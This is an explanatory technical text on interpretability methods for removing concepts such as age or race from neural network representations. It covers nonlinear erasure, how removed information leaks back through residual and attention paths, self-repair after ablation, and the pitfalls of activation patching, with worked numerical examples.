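Several groups have since tried to hide concepts from nonlinear classifiers as well. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines the aim using mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. The erased vector should reveal almost nothing about the concept and as much as possible about the original vector. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that this is intractable in general without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. *Nonlinear Concept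 Erasure* (2025) still called the task "largely an open problem".

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods leave a good deal of the unwanted information in place. On three datasets, nonlinear classifiers recovered gender or race from the best earlier method's output with an accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to minimize a measure of dependence that, for a suitable choice of functions, is zero only if two variables are independent. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about chance, but also removed some of the other information. This loss was smaller for representations from more capable models.

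Researchers still disagree about how much other information must be lost when a feature is removed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares methods on BERT vectors at the point where gender could be predicted with only about 56% accuracy, which is near chance. Obliviator kept 56% accuracy at predicting profession, or 61% when its training used the profession labels. The paper's own method kept about 74% without those labels. It trains an encoder *e* and a decoder together. The encoder's output *e*(*x*) has to be independent of the concept *c*, and the decoder has to rebuild the original vector *x* from *e*(*x*) and *c*, so *e*(*x*) must keep everything in *x* except the concept.

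Simai and colleagues prove that perfect independence and perfect reconstruction are together sufficient for complete erasure with no other information lost. The proof assumes that *x* is determined by *c* and a second factor that is independent of *c*. If age and income are correlated, for example, no method can remove all the information about age and keep all the information about income. They state explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the two conditions.

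Independence alone does not guarantee concept-level noninterference. In the earlier coin-flip example, where the model approves young applicants on heads and old ones on tails, an encoder that outputs only the decision meets both conditions, because the decision is independent of age and, together with age, determines the coin flip. But if the coin flip stays the same, changing the applicant's age changes the decision. Simai and colleagues exclude such cases by also assuming that no relabeling of the second factor leaves its distribution unchanged. A fair coin violates this assumption because swapping heads and tails leaves its distribution the same. Under this assumption, the encoder gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in the concept, which is concept-level noninterference at that site.

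Putting an erased vector back into a language model creates further problems. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, in which case the next layer can't take it as input. Simai and colleagues can decode their vector with a fixed concept value, but the reconstruction errors accumulate over a long text. When generating text, they therefore add only the difference between two decoded versions to the original *h*. Like one of the autoencoder edits, this keeps the reconstruction error and any information about the concept that the error contains.

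MANCE keeps the original dimensions. It trains a nonlinear probe and moves each vector to weaken the probe's prediction, using only directions in which nearby natural activations also vary. Every eight rounds it trains a new probe from scratch, because a new probe can detect signals that remain after earlier edits have removed the most obvious one. In 119 test settings, the strongest version, which starts with LEACE, outperformed Obliviator under the same limits on damage to other concepts. But MANCE needs a neighbor search and a matrix decomposition for every vector in every round, while LEACE needs only a single affine map. Even when a probe's accuracy falls to chance, a different probe may still detect the feature.

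Nonlinear methods can also remove one chosen feature instead of all information about a concept. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) replaces the direction with a trained invertible network φ and edits *h* to φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) + α*e*₁), where *e*₁ is the first standard basis vector. This changes only the first coordinate of φ(*h*), and α can be chosen for each input so that the coordinate always ends at the same value. In tests on two chat models, restricting φ to a linear map removed nearly all of the edit's effect on behavior, which suggests that some features don't lie along any single direction.

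### Race and gender in simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried removal on a decision much like the bank's. They gave four open-weight models 111 real IT résumés and asked for a yes or no on whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé appeared several times, with names and pronouns changed to signal the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender. The prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate and, in some runs, a description of Meta from its careers page. The instructions kept the race gap below about 2 points on average without the company description, but all four models favored Black candidates when it was included.

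To find the directions, they took the average activations for each group on a separate set of invented decision scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. At every layer and token they then applied

*v*′ = *v* − Σ (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where the sum runs over the race direction and the gender direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. They chose the midpoint because setting the components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

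The formula applies both corrections at once, so each component is exactly *b* only if the two directions are at right angles. Unlike LEACE, it also does not generally make the group means equal. Dividing by the standard deviations turns *u* away from the difference between the means, so part of that difference remains after the edit.

The edit nevertheless removed most of the bias. The gaps below are averages over the four instructions, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favored Black or female candidates. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

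| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | Share interviewed | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |

Results for single instructions varied more. With one of them, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 48% to 67% for white candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Closing the gap didn't require raising both rates, so the edit probably changed something besides race and gender.

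Of the three definitions, this design tests the span-level one, because the two members of a pair differ only in the name and pronouns. It tests only a few fillings of the span and records a yes or no instead of the full distribution. The gap is an average, so opposite changes on different résumés can cancel. The experiment doesn't test coordinate-level noninterference, which would require overwriting the race component upstream and observing the output.

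A second experiment comes closer to the concept-level definition. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B each favored candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, which used the directions from the invented scenarios, they favored candidates from the mostly white colleges by 1.0 and 2.1 points, respectively. The same directions thus reduced the effect of both names and colleges, which suggests that they capture something about race and not only about names. However, the colleges may also differ in prestige and other respects, and a résumé can reveal race in many ways that neither experiment varied.

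## How removed information gets past the removal

A removal can be complete at one site and still leave the output dependent on the flagged feature, because a transformer has many routes from input to output. Suppose the bank projects the age direction out of the residual stream at the last position after layer 10. Information about age can still get through in four ways:

- The residual connection carries forward anything that layers 1 to 10 computed from age and wrote along other directions.
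- Later layers recompute the feature from correlated signals. An MLP in layer 11 can estimate age from a job title and years of employment, then write the estimate along the direction that the bank has just cleared.
- Attention fetches the feature from other positions. The token "1983" has its own vector, which the edit didn't touch, and a head in layer 11 can copy from it.
- Normalization rescales all the other entries wherever the age component is still present when the model computes the shared divisor.

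### Cutting every path

A forward pass is a causal graph, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect*. Each internal value is a node, with arrows coming from the values used to compute it. Holding a node constant deletes the arrows into it, because earlier values can no longer affect it. The output can't depend on the source if every path from the source to the output passes through a deleted arrow. If any path stays open, the output generally does depend on the source, except when the effects of open paths cancel exactly, as in the earlier network whose output was always 0.

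Two small graphs show the difference:

```
Graph 1:   s --> a --> b --> output

Graph 2:   s --> a --> b --> output
           s --------> b
```

Here *s* is a number that encodes the applicant's age, *a* = 2*s* is the output of one block, and *b* is the state after that block. In graph 1, *b* = *a*, so holding *a* at zero makes the final output the same for every applicant. Graph 2 adds a residual connection, so *b* = *s* + *a* = 3*s*. Holding *a* at zero now leaves *b* = *s*, so the final output still reveals the age. Holding *b* constant would cut both paths, but it would also discard anything else that *b* contains.

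A full transformer needs far more cuts. In the earlier example with 100 tokens and 32 layers, information from the token at position 10 can reach the final state at position 100 along 91 paths that share no intermediate state. Attention in layer 1 can copy the information to any position from 10 to 100, the residual connection can carry it up to layer 31, and attention in layer 32 can bring it to position 100. Any removal that leaves the token and the final state alone therefore has to act on at least 91 states. Holding the whole vector constant at all 91 positions after one layer would be enough.

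A projection holds only one component of each vector constant, so to apply the condition we have to split every state into two nodes, the component along *u* and the rest. The source has arrows into both nodes, and later blocks have arrows from the rest back into the *u* component. Projecting out *u* after every write closes the paths through the *u* component but leaves those through the rest open. Age still reached the output this way, through *g*, in the network with two numbers.

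### An erased quantity that came back

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly erased information can return. Their model, AION-1, is a transformer with a 12-block encoder that takes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They used it to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion, which indicates the galaxy's distance.

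These predictions depend partly on how spread out a galaxy looks. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556. R² is the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain, so perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

They then tried to erase spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. They fitted a LEACE edit, which hides a quantity from every linear predictor, and applied it to every token after block 1. As a control, they fitted the same kind of edit to randomly shuffled labels. The table gives the R² of linear probes for spatial extent on 13,551 galaxies not used for fitting.

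| Where the probe reads | No erasure | Spatial extent erased | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 0.903 | about 0 | 0.902 |
| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |

A single attention sublayer was enough to make the quantity almost as readable as it would have been without the edit.

One reason may be that the researchers fitted the edit to each galaxy's average over all its tokens, so the guarantee doesn't cover individual tokens. Suppose one token contains +*s* and another −*s*. Their average is zero whatever *s* is, but an attention head that gives them weights of 3/4 and 1/4 outputs 0.5*s*. Nonlinear traces of the erased information could also have survived within each token. Zhang and colleagues say their measurements don't establish whether the encoder recomputes the erased representation or forms a different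 one. AION-1 lets every token attend to every other, so information may return more slowly in a decoder-only language model.

These results come from probes, so they don't show that the model uses the information. A probe for redshift at the end of the encoder reached 0.865 after the erasure, compared with 0.918 without it and 0.908 with the control edit. This is some evidence that the returned version was an imperfect substitute, though it also comes from a probe rather than from the model's own redshift prediction.

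Probes can also miss information that a network still uses. *Inference Dynamics* (Jiang et al., 2026) points out that an image classifier's decision can still depend on a visual cue after a linear probe has almost stopped detecting it. The network may encode the cue nonlinearly, spread it over other units, or have already used it in later computation.

Removing the component that a probe ranks highest can be just as misleading. One head in AION-1's first block predicted spatial extent best, with an R² of 0.767. Setting its output to zero changed R² for redshift by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies, from the most compact to the most extended. The other eleven heads together still predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.771. If the bank removed only the head that best predicts age and saw no change, it could wrongly conclude that its model ignores age.

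### Components that erase earlier writes

Some components remove information from the residual stream as part of the model's normal operation. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a small four-layer language model. A head in the first layer writes a vector *b* to the stream. They measured how much of *b* remains in a later state *a* as (*a*·*b*)/‖*b*‖², which is 1 if *b* is fully present and 0 if it is gone.

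The median stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to *b* and together canceled about 91% of it. When the researchers removed *b* from the values these heads copy, 0.91 of it remained in the stream. The cancellation therefore depends on these heads reading what the first head wrote.

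A feature can thus look absent at a late site because the model has already used it and cleared it away, so removing it there is too late. The type of removal also matters. If an engineer recorded *b* and subtracted it after the third layer's attention, the remaining share would go from 0.12 to −0.88, leaving more of the feature in the stream than before, with the sign reversed. Projecting out the direction of *b* avoids this problem.

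Erasure also distorts direct effect, a common measure of a component's importance. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a token's final score, or logit, if no later component responds to that output. For a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the direct effect of the first-layer head favored "bottom" over "top". It still did when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so the preference didn't depend on the prompt.

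### Compensation after ablation

If one component adds *x* to a token's logit and a later component reads this and adds −0.7*x*, together they contribute 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this example to show why ablation can be misleading. Setting the first component to zero also stops the second from subtracting anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, although the first component's direct effect was *x*. The 0.7*x* difference is due to self-repair, in which later components change in ways that offset an ablation.

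Kevin Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. The combined direct effect of eight other heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, which compensated for most of the loss.

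McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern when Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, recalled facts. For each of 1,209 prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's favored token, also lowered it less. The response was most regular at layer 23, where the effect of the replacement explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Wang and colleagues had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

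Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data. They then compared several models on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation.

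Part of the effect came from the final normalization. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, and no later component responds, the change in a token's logit is

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so *S*/*S*′ is slightly above 1. Suppose the ratio is 1.02, the logit is 10, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The new logit is 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even if no later head or MLP responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalization offsets 30% of a head's direct effect.

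A few neurons that erase what earlier components wrote accounted for much of the remaining self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Because the causes varied, the researchers thought it unlikely that self-repair has one clear mechanism.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons responsible for 53–57% of the model's margin in favor of the right answer.

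They then varied the core's value gradually instead of deleting it. If a core neuron has the value *a* on a statement and *a*′ on its partner, they set it to

(*a* + *a*′)/2 + λ(*a* − *a*′)/2,

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. The components were single neurons or other fixed directions in which a head or MLP writes. To find the contribution *E* of one of them, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Their affine law says that

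*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which pushes against the core's signal. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 at a dose of −1, with the results for true and false statements added together. The straight line through these points has a slope of −1.6. According to the affine law, the neuron's sensitivity to the core stayed the same, and only the core's signal changed. An experimenter who compared only the two endpoints might instead conclude that the neuron had switched from opposing the right answer to restoring it.

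Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was at most 9% of a direction's range, and R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until the core's signal fell below some threshold would have produced a bend in the response rather than a straight line.

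Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists before any ablation, and that an ablation only releases it. As evidence, they found that γ tends to be larger in magnitude where a component's input weights align with the direction in which the core writes. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, and calculating the alignment doesn't require running the model. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

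The main experiments cover only one task and one answer position, and the law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. The ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to the sampled directions, which raise or lower words related to truth and falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the neurons checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This is perhaps because changing one or two neurons affects the length of the vector less than replacing a whole head's output.

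The dose also shows why standard ablations are hard to compare. Suppose a core neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap, and +2 for the false one, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. Setting it to its average of 2 gives a dose of 0 for both.

### Standing opposition or dormant backup

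Gong and colleagues instead describe self-repair as the activation of dormant backups. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and derivatives in the intact model, and that ablating either one alone can have no effect. The difference appears only after the main component is removed, so their method ranks components by how much the effect of ablating them grows after that removal. It identified GPT-2 small's eight known backup heads much better than the best method that examined only the intact model.

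They also ablated the three main heads while holding the eight backups at their original outputs, which caused a further loss of 0.57 logits. This shows that the backups' response preserves the answer, but both accounts predict that. The backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. A counterweight can also make a positive contribution like this, as long as the contribution grows when the main signal weakens.

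*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the compensation on the same task into parts. After ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, other changes restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, which fits the account of standing opposition well. The net response of all other heads and MLPs, which could include both kinds of component, contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed the remaining 0.14.

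If the opposition is always present, an engineer can look for it in the intact model and its weights before removing anything. But if backups can be dormant, each removal may make new components important, so the engineer has to search again after each one.

### What an unchanged output can mean

Under either account, the change in output is not a good measure of containment. A toy model from McGrath and colleagues helps explain why. In it, a source *u* determines *x*, with *x* = *u*, and the output is *x* plus the contribution of a second component. The table shows what happens when an engineer sets *x* to zero while *u* is nonzero. Its third row uses Rushing and Nanda's example.

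| Second component | Output before removal | Output after removal | Drop in output | Does *u* still affect the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *u* | 0 | *u* | No |
| Adds −*x* | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Adds −0.7*x* | 0.3*u* | 0 | 0.3*u* | No |
| Adds *u* if *x* ≠ *u* | *u* | *u* | 0 | Yes, completely |

The drop is zero in both the second row, where the output never depended on *u*, and the fourth, where the backup reads *u* directly and the removal therefore fails to contain it. A backup with its own path from the source causes leakage, but a counterweight that receives information about the feature only from the removed component does not, however much it changes the output. To tell them apart, the engineer has to keep the removal in place and vary the source, because noninterference is a comparison between two outputs of the edited model, not between the edited model and the original.

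In the true-or-false experiment, information about the statement also reached the answer by routes outside the core. When the researchers gave the core the partner statement's value, the models still favored the right answer on average, with 43–47% of the original margin. The affine law can locate some of these routes. At dose 0, the core has the same value for both statements in a pair, so a later component with a nonzero "own" term must get information about the statement from elsewhere.

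The size of the drop also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed a direct effect of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, offset the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38. The largest model did compensate in part. In a separate test with a direct effect of about 0.85 logits, it lost 0.58, and 0.88 when the researchers kept selected backup heads from responding. The same drop in output can therefore correspond to very different amounts of removed computation in two models.

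## Causal tracing and patching as tests for influence

Activation patching is the most direct way to produce the pair of runs that noninterference compares inside a network. Suppose a researcher suspects that a number *f* in the bank's model carries the applicant's age. They run the model on a 60-year-old's application and store the value of *f*. They then run it twice on a 30-year-old's application, first unaltered and then with *f* replaced by the stored value. If the two outputs differ, coordinate-level noninterference does not hold.

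If the outputs match, the researcher has tested only that one pair. If 1,000 randomly drawn pairs all match, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would differ, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. More matches lower this limit, but never to zero. The limit also applies only to pairs from the same source, so it may not cover an oddly worded application or a deliberate attack. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) accordingly treats a patching score as an average over a stated population of interventions, whose definition includes the rule for choosing the components to patch.

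### From causal tracing to attention knockout

Researchers developed patching to find the parts of a model that produce a behavior, not to certify that a part has no influence. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store every internal state.
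2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, so the model will usually get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean state at one token and layer.

The indirect effect of that state is

P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run).

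Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token.

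Restoring a state affects everything downstream of it, but path patching is more selective. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), their study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. To measure one head's direct effect on a later component, they change that head's output, hold all the other heads at their original values, and record the later component's new value. They then rerun the model with only that value changed.

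Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example has two blocks with residual connections, so that *A* = *x* + *f*₀(*x*) and the output is *A* + *f*₁(*A*). Giving each path its own copy of the input turns the output into

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

Changing *x*₃ alone tests the path that runs through both blocks. Suppose *f*₀(*x*) = 2*x*, *f*₁(*A*) = *A*² and the input is 1. The output is then 9 + 3 = 12. Setting only *x*₃ to 0 gives 1 + 3 = 4. Setting the first block's output to 0 everywhere gives 1 + 1 = 2, because this also changes the path that skips the second block.

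In the strictest version of this test, a set of paths is unimportant only if changing their input leaves the output unchanged for every pair of inputs in a chosen dataset. This is noninterference for those paths, restricted to the dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found it too strict for trained networks, where almost every component would count as important, so they measure the average change instead. With this measure, they tested a simple account of how two heads in a two-layer model continue a repeated phrase. The first version's paths explained 28.2% of the heads' effect, and a refined set explained 48.6%, so the omitted paths still carried about half of the effect even in this small network.

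Attention knockout blocks attention between two token positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied it to the last position of about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking that position's attention to the subject in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in the 28-layer GPT-J, reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject later.

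A knockout of this kind is an incomplete mask, because information about the subject can still reach the last position in layers outside the window or through other tokens that have attended to the subject. The experiment also compares the masked model with the unmasked one, rather than comparing the masked model's behavior on two inputs.

### Choosing the replacement value

In patching experiments, researchers have replaced a component's value with zero, the average over many inputs, the value from another input, or a value that results from noise. The choice can change the conclusion, as three small components show. In each example, *h* is the component's value, and half of the bank's applicants are old and half are young.

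- The first component always has the value 5, which the model adds to its output.
- The second is 0 for young applicants and 2 for old ones, but the next layer turns it into *h*(2 − *h*), which is 0 for both groups.
- The third is also 0 for young applicants and 2 for old ones, and the model adds it to its output directly.

The table shows how much each replacement changes the output.

| Replacement | First component | Second component | Third component |
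|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 0 | −2 for old, 0 for young |
| Average | 0 | +1 | −1 for old, +1 for young |
| Value from the other age group | 0 | 0 | −2 for old, +2 for young |

Age influences the output only through the third component, and only the swap between age groups gives the right result for all three. The first two components also violate coordinate-level noninterference, because the definition covers every value of *h*, including those that never occur, but the bank cares about the values that real applications produce. A change after a swap shows that the model responds to a value it computes for someone, whereas a change after inserting zero or an average may only show that later layers malfunction on an unfamiliar value.

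Noise raises the same problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swaps such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". When they restored groups of MLPs in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak for swaps. In GPT-2 small, one early head normally detects the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task. Under noise it mostly stopped attending to the name's first occurrence, and this helpful head then appeared harmful in the results. Zhang and Nanda see this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms, and they recommend swaps. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the results also depend heavily on the amount of noise, since a model can still answer correctly if the noise is slightly weaker.

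A swap reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a question about which country they lead will not reveal a component that recognizes that the answer is a country. This is a drawback for explaining the whole behavior, but it suits noninterference, which concerns only the flagged difference. Writing two texts that differ in nothing else is again the hard part. A swap at a single site also places a value from one input among activations from another, a combination that may never occur naturally.

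Causal tracing with noise is still in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion models and reports the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovers. Other recent work emphasizes controls more. A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes confirming that corrupted prompts resemble normal ones, repeating the test with other metrics and prompts, and looking for redundant components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states as a control, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each effect with that of an arbitrary perturbation of the same size and location.

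### Effects that cancel or hide each other

In the last row of the table, the third component's effects average to zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sometimes want effects to cancel this way. If they ask a model which of two animals is bigger in half the prompts and which is smaller in the other half, any preference for common words cancels out and the knowledge about animals remains. But where rare failures matter, they suggest measuring the largest effect instead of the average.

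Averages can also misrepresent individual prompts. Meng and colleagues' average over 1,000 facts has a clear peak in the middle layers, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many of the facts don't show this pattern individually.

Redundant components make null results harder to interpret. Patching a site can have no effect even when the site holds the relevant information, because another site may hold a copy. The usual reading of a null result, given in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, is that the information was "encoded elsewhere". Suppose two heads each output 1 for old applicants and 0 for young ones, and the model outputs the larger of the two numbers. For an old applicant, changing either head's output to 0 has no effect, because the other head still outputs 1. For a young applicant, changing either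 head's output to 1 raises the model's output from 0 to 1. If the model output the smaller number instead, only the change for the old applicant would have an effect. Noninterference covers both kinds of applicant, so a tester should patch in both directions.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much results depend on the direction of patching. Most current studies use noising, which inserts a value from the corrupted prompt into the clean run; denoising does the reverse. In the Mary-and-John task, denoising one of GPT-2 small's main name-copying heads added 2.575 logits, the most of any head, but noising it removed only 0.294. The difference is an interaction between this head and the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later computation is affine over the relevant range, and that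 its upper bound shrinks as the two prompts' activations get closer together. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

Testing heads one at a time also can't predict the effect of patching a group. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the right name's lead by 3.68 logits, while patching only the 26 heads known to perform the task reduced it by 4.75. The other 118 heads helped when those 26 were intact but favored the wrong name when the 26 were patched. Some of this reversal is the compensation described earlier. An exhaustive test would have to cover about 2 × 10⁴³ groups of heads, even for a single pair of prompts.

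### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to edit the model. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts where such edits succeed. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and tried to replace each one by editing different layers.

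The average success score for edits was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, although tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

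Replacing a fact is a different task from removing one, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model answer a noisy prompt correctly. Tracing helped most with the last task, which closely resembles causal tracing itself, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation. For the other tasks, including erasure, it explained at most about 1.5% more. The bank therefore can't assume that the layer where a patch best restores age is the best place to remove it.

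Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change can override it, so they don't consider the tracing results wrong. Many layers may be able to store a fact even if only some do. Their experiments covered short English facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of information could behave differently.

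### A patch that opens a new path

Patching a direction can also create a path that the unpatched model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that converts its input *x* into *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The first coordinate is disconnected, so changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero in normal use but would affect the output if it changed. The input reaches the output through the third.

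Patching along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The difference between the two runs comes from the first coordinate and the effect on the output comes from the second, yet the patch changes the output exactly as if *v* carried the input.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in the Mary-and-John sentence. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as desired. In each of this model's MLPs, at least three quarters of the activation space is disconnected, because the output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to only 768 numbers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's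 lead in logits. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| Direction found in that MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |

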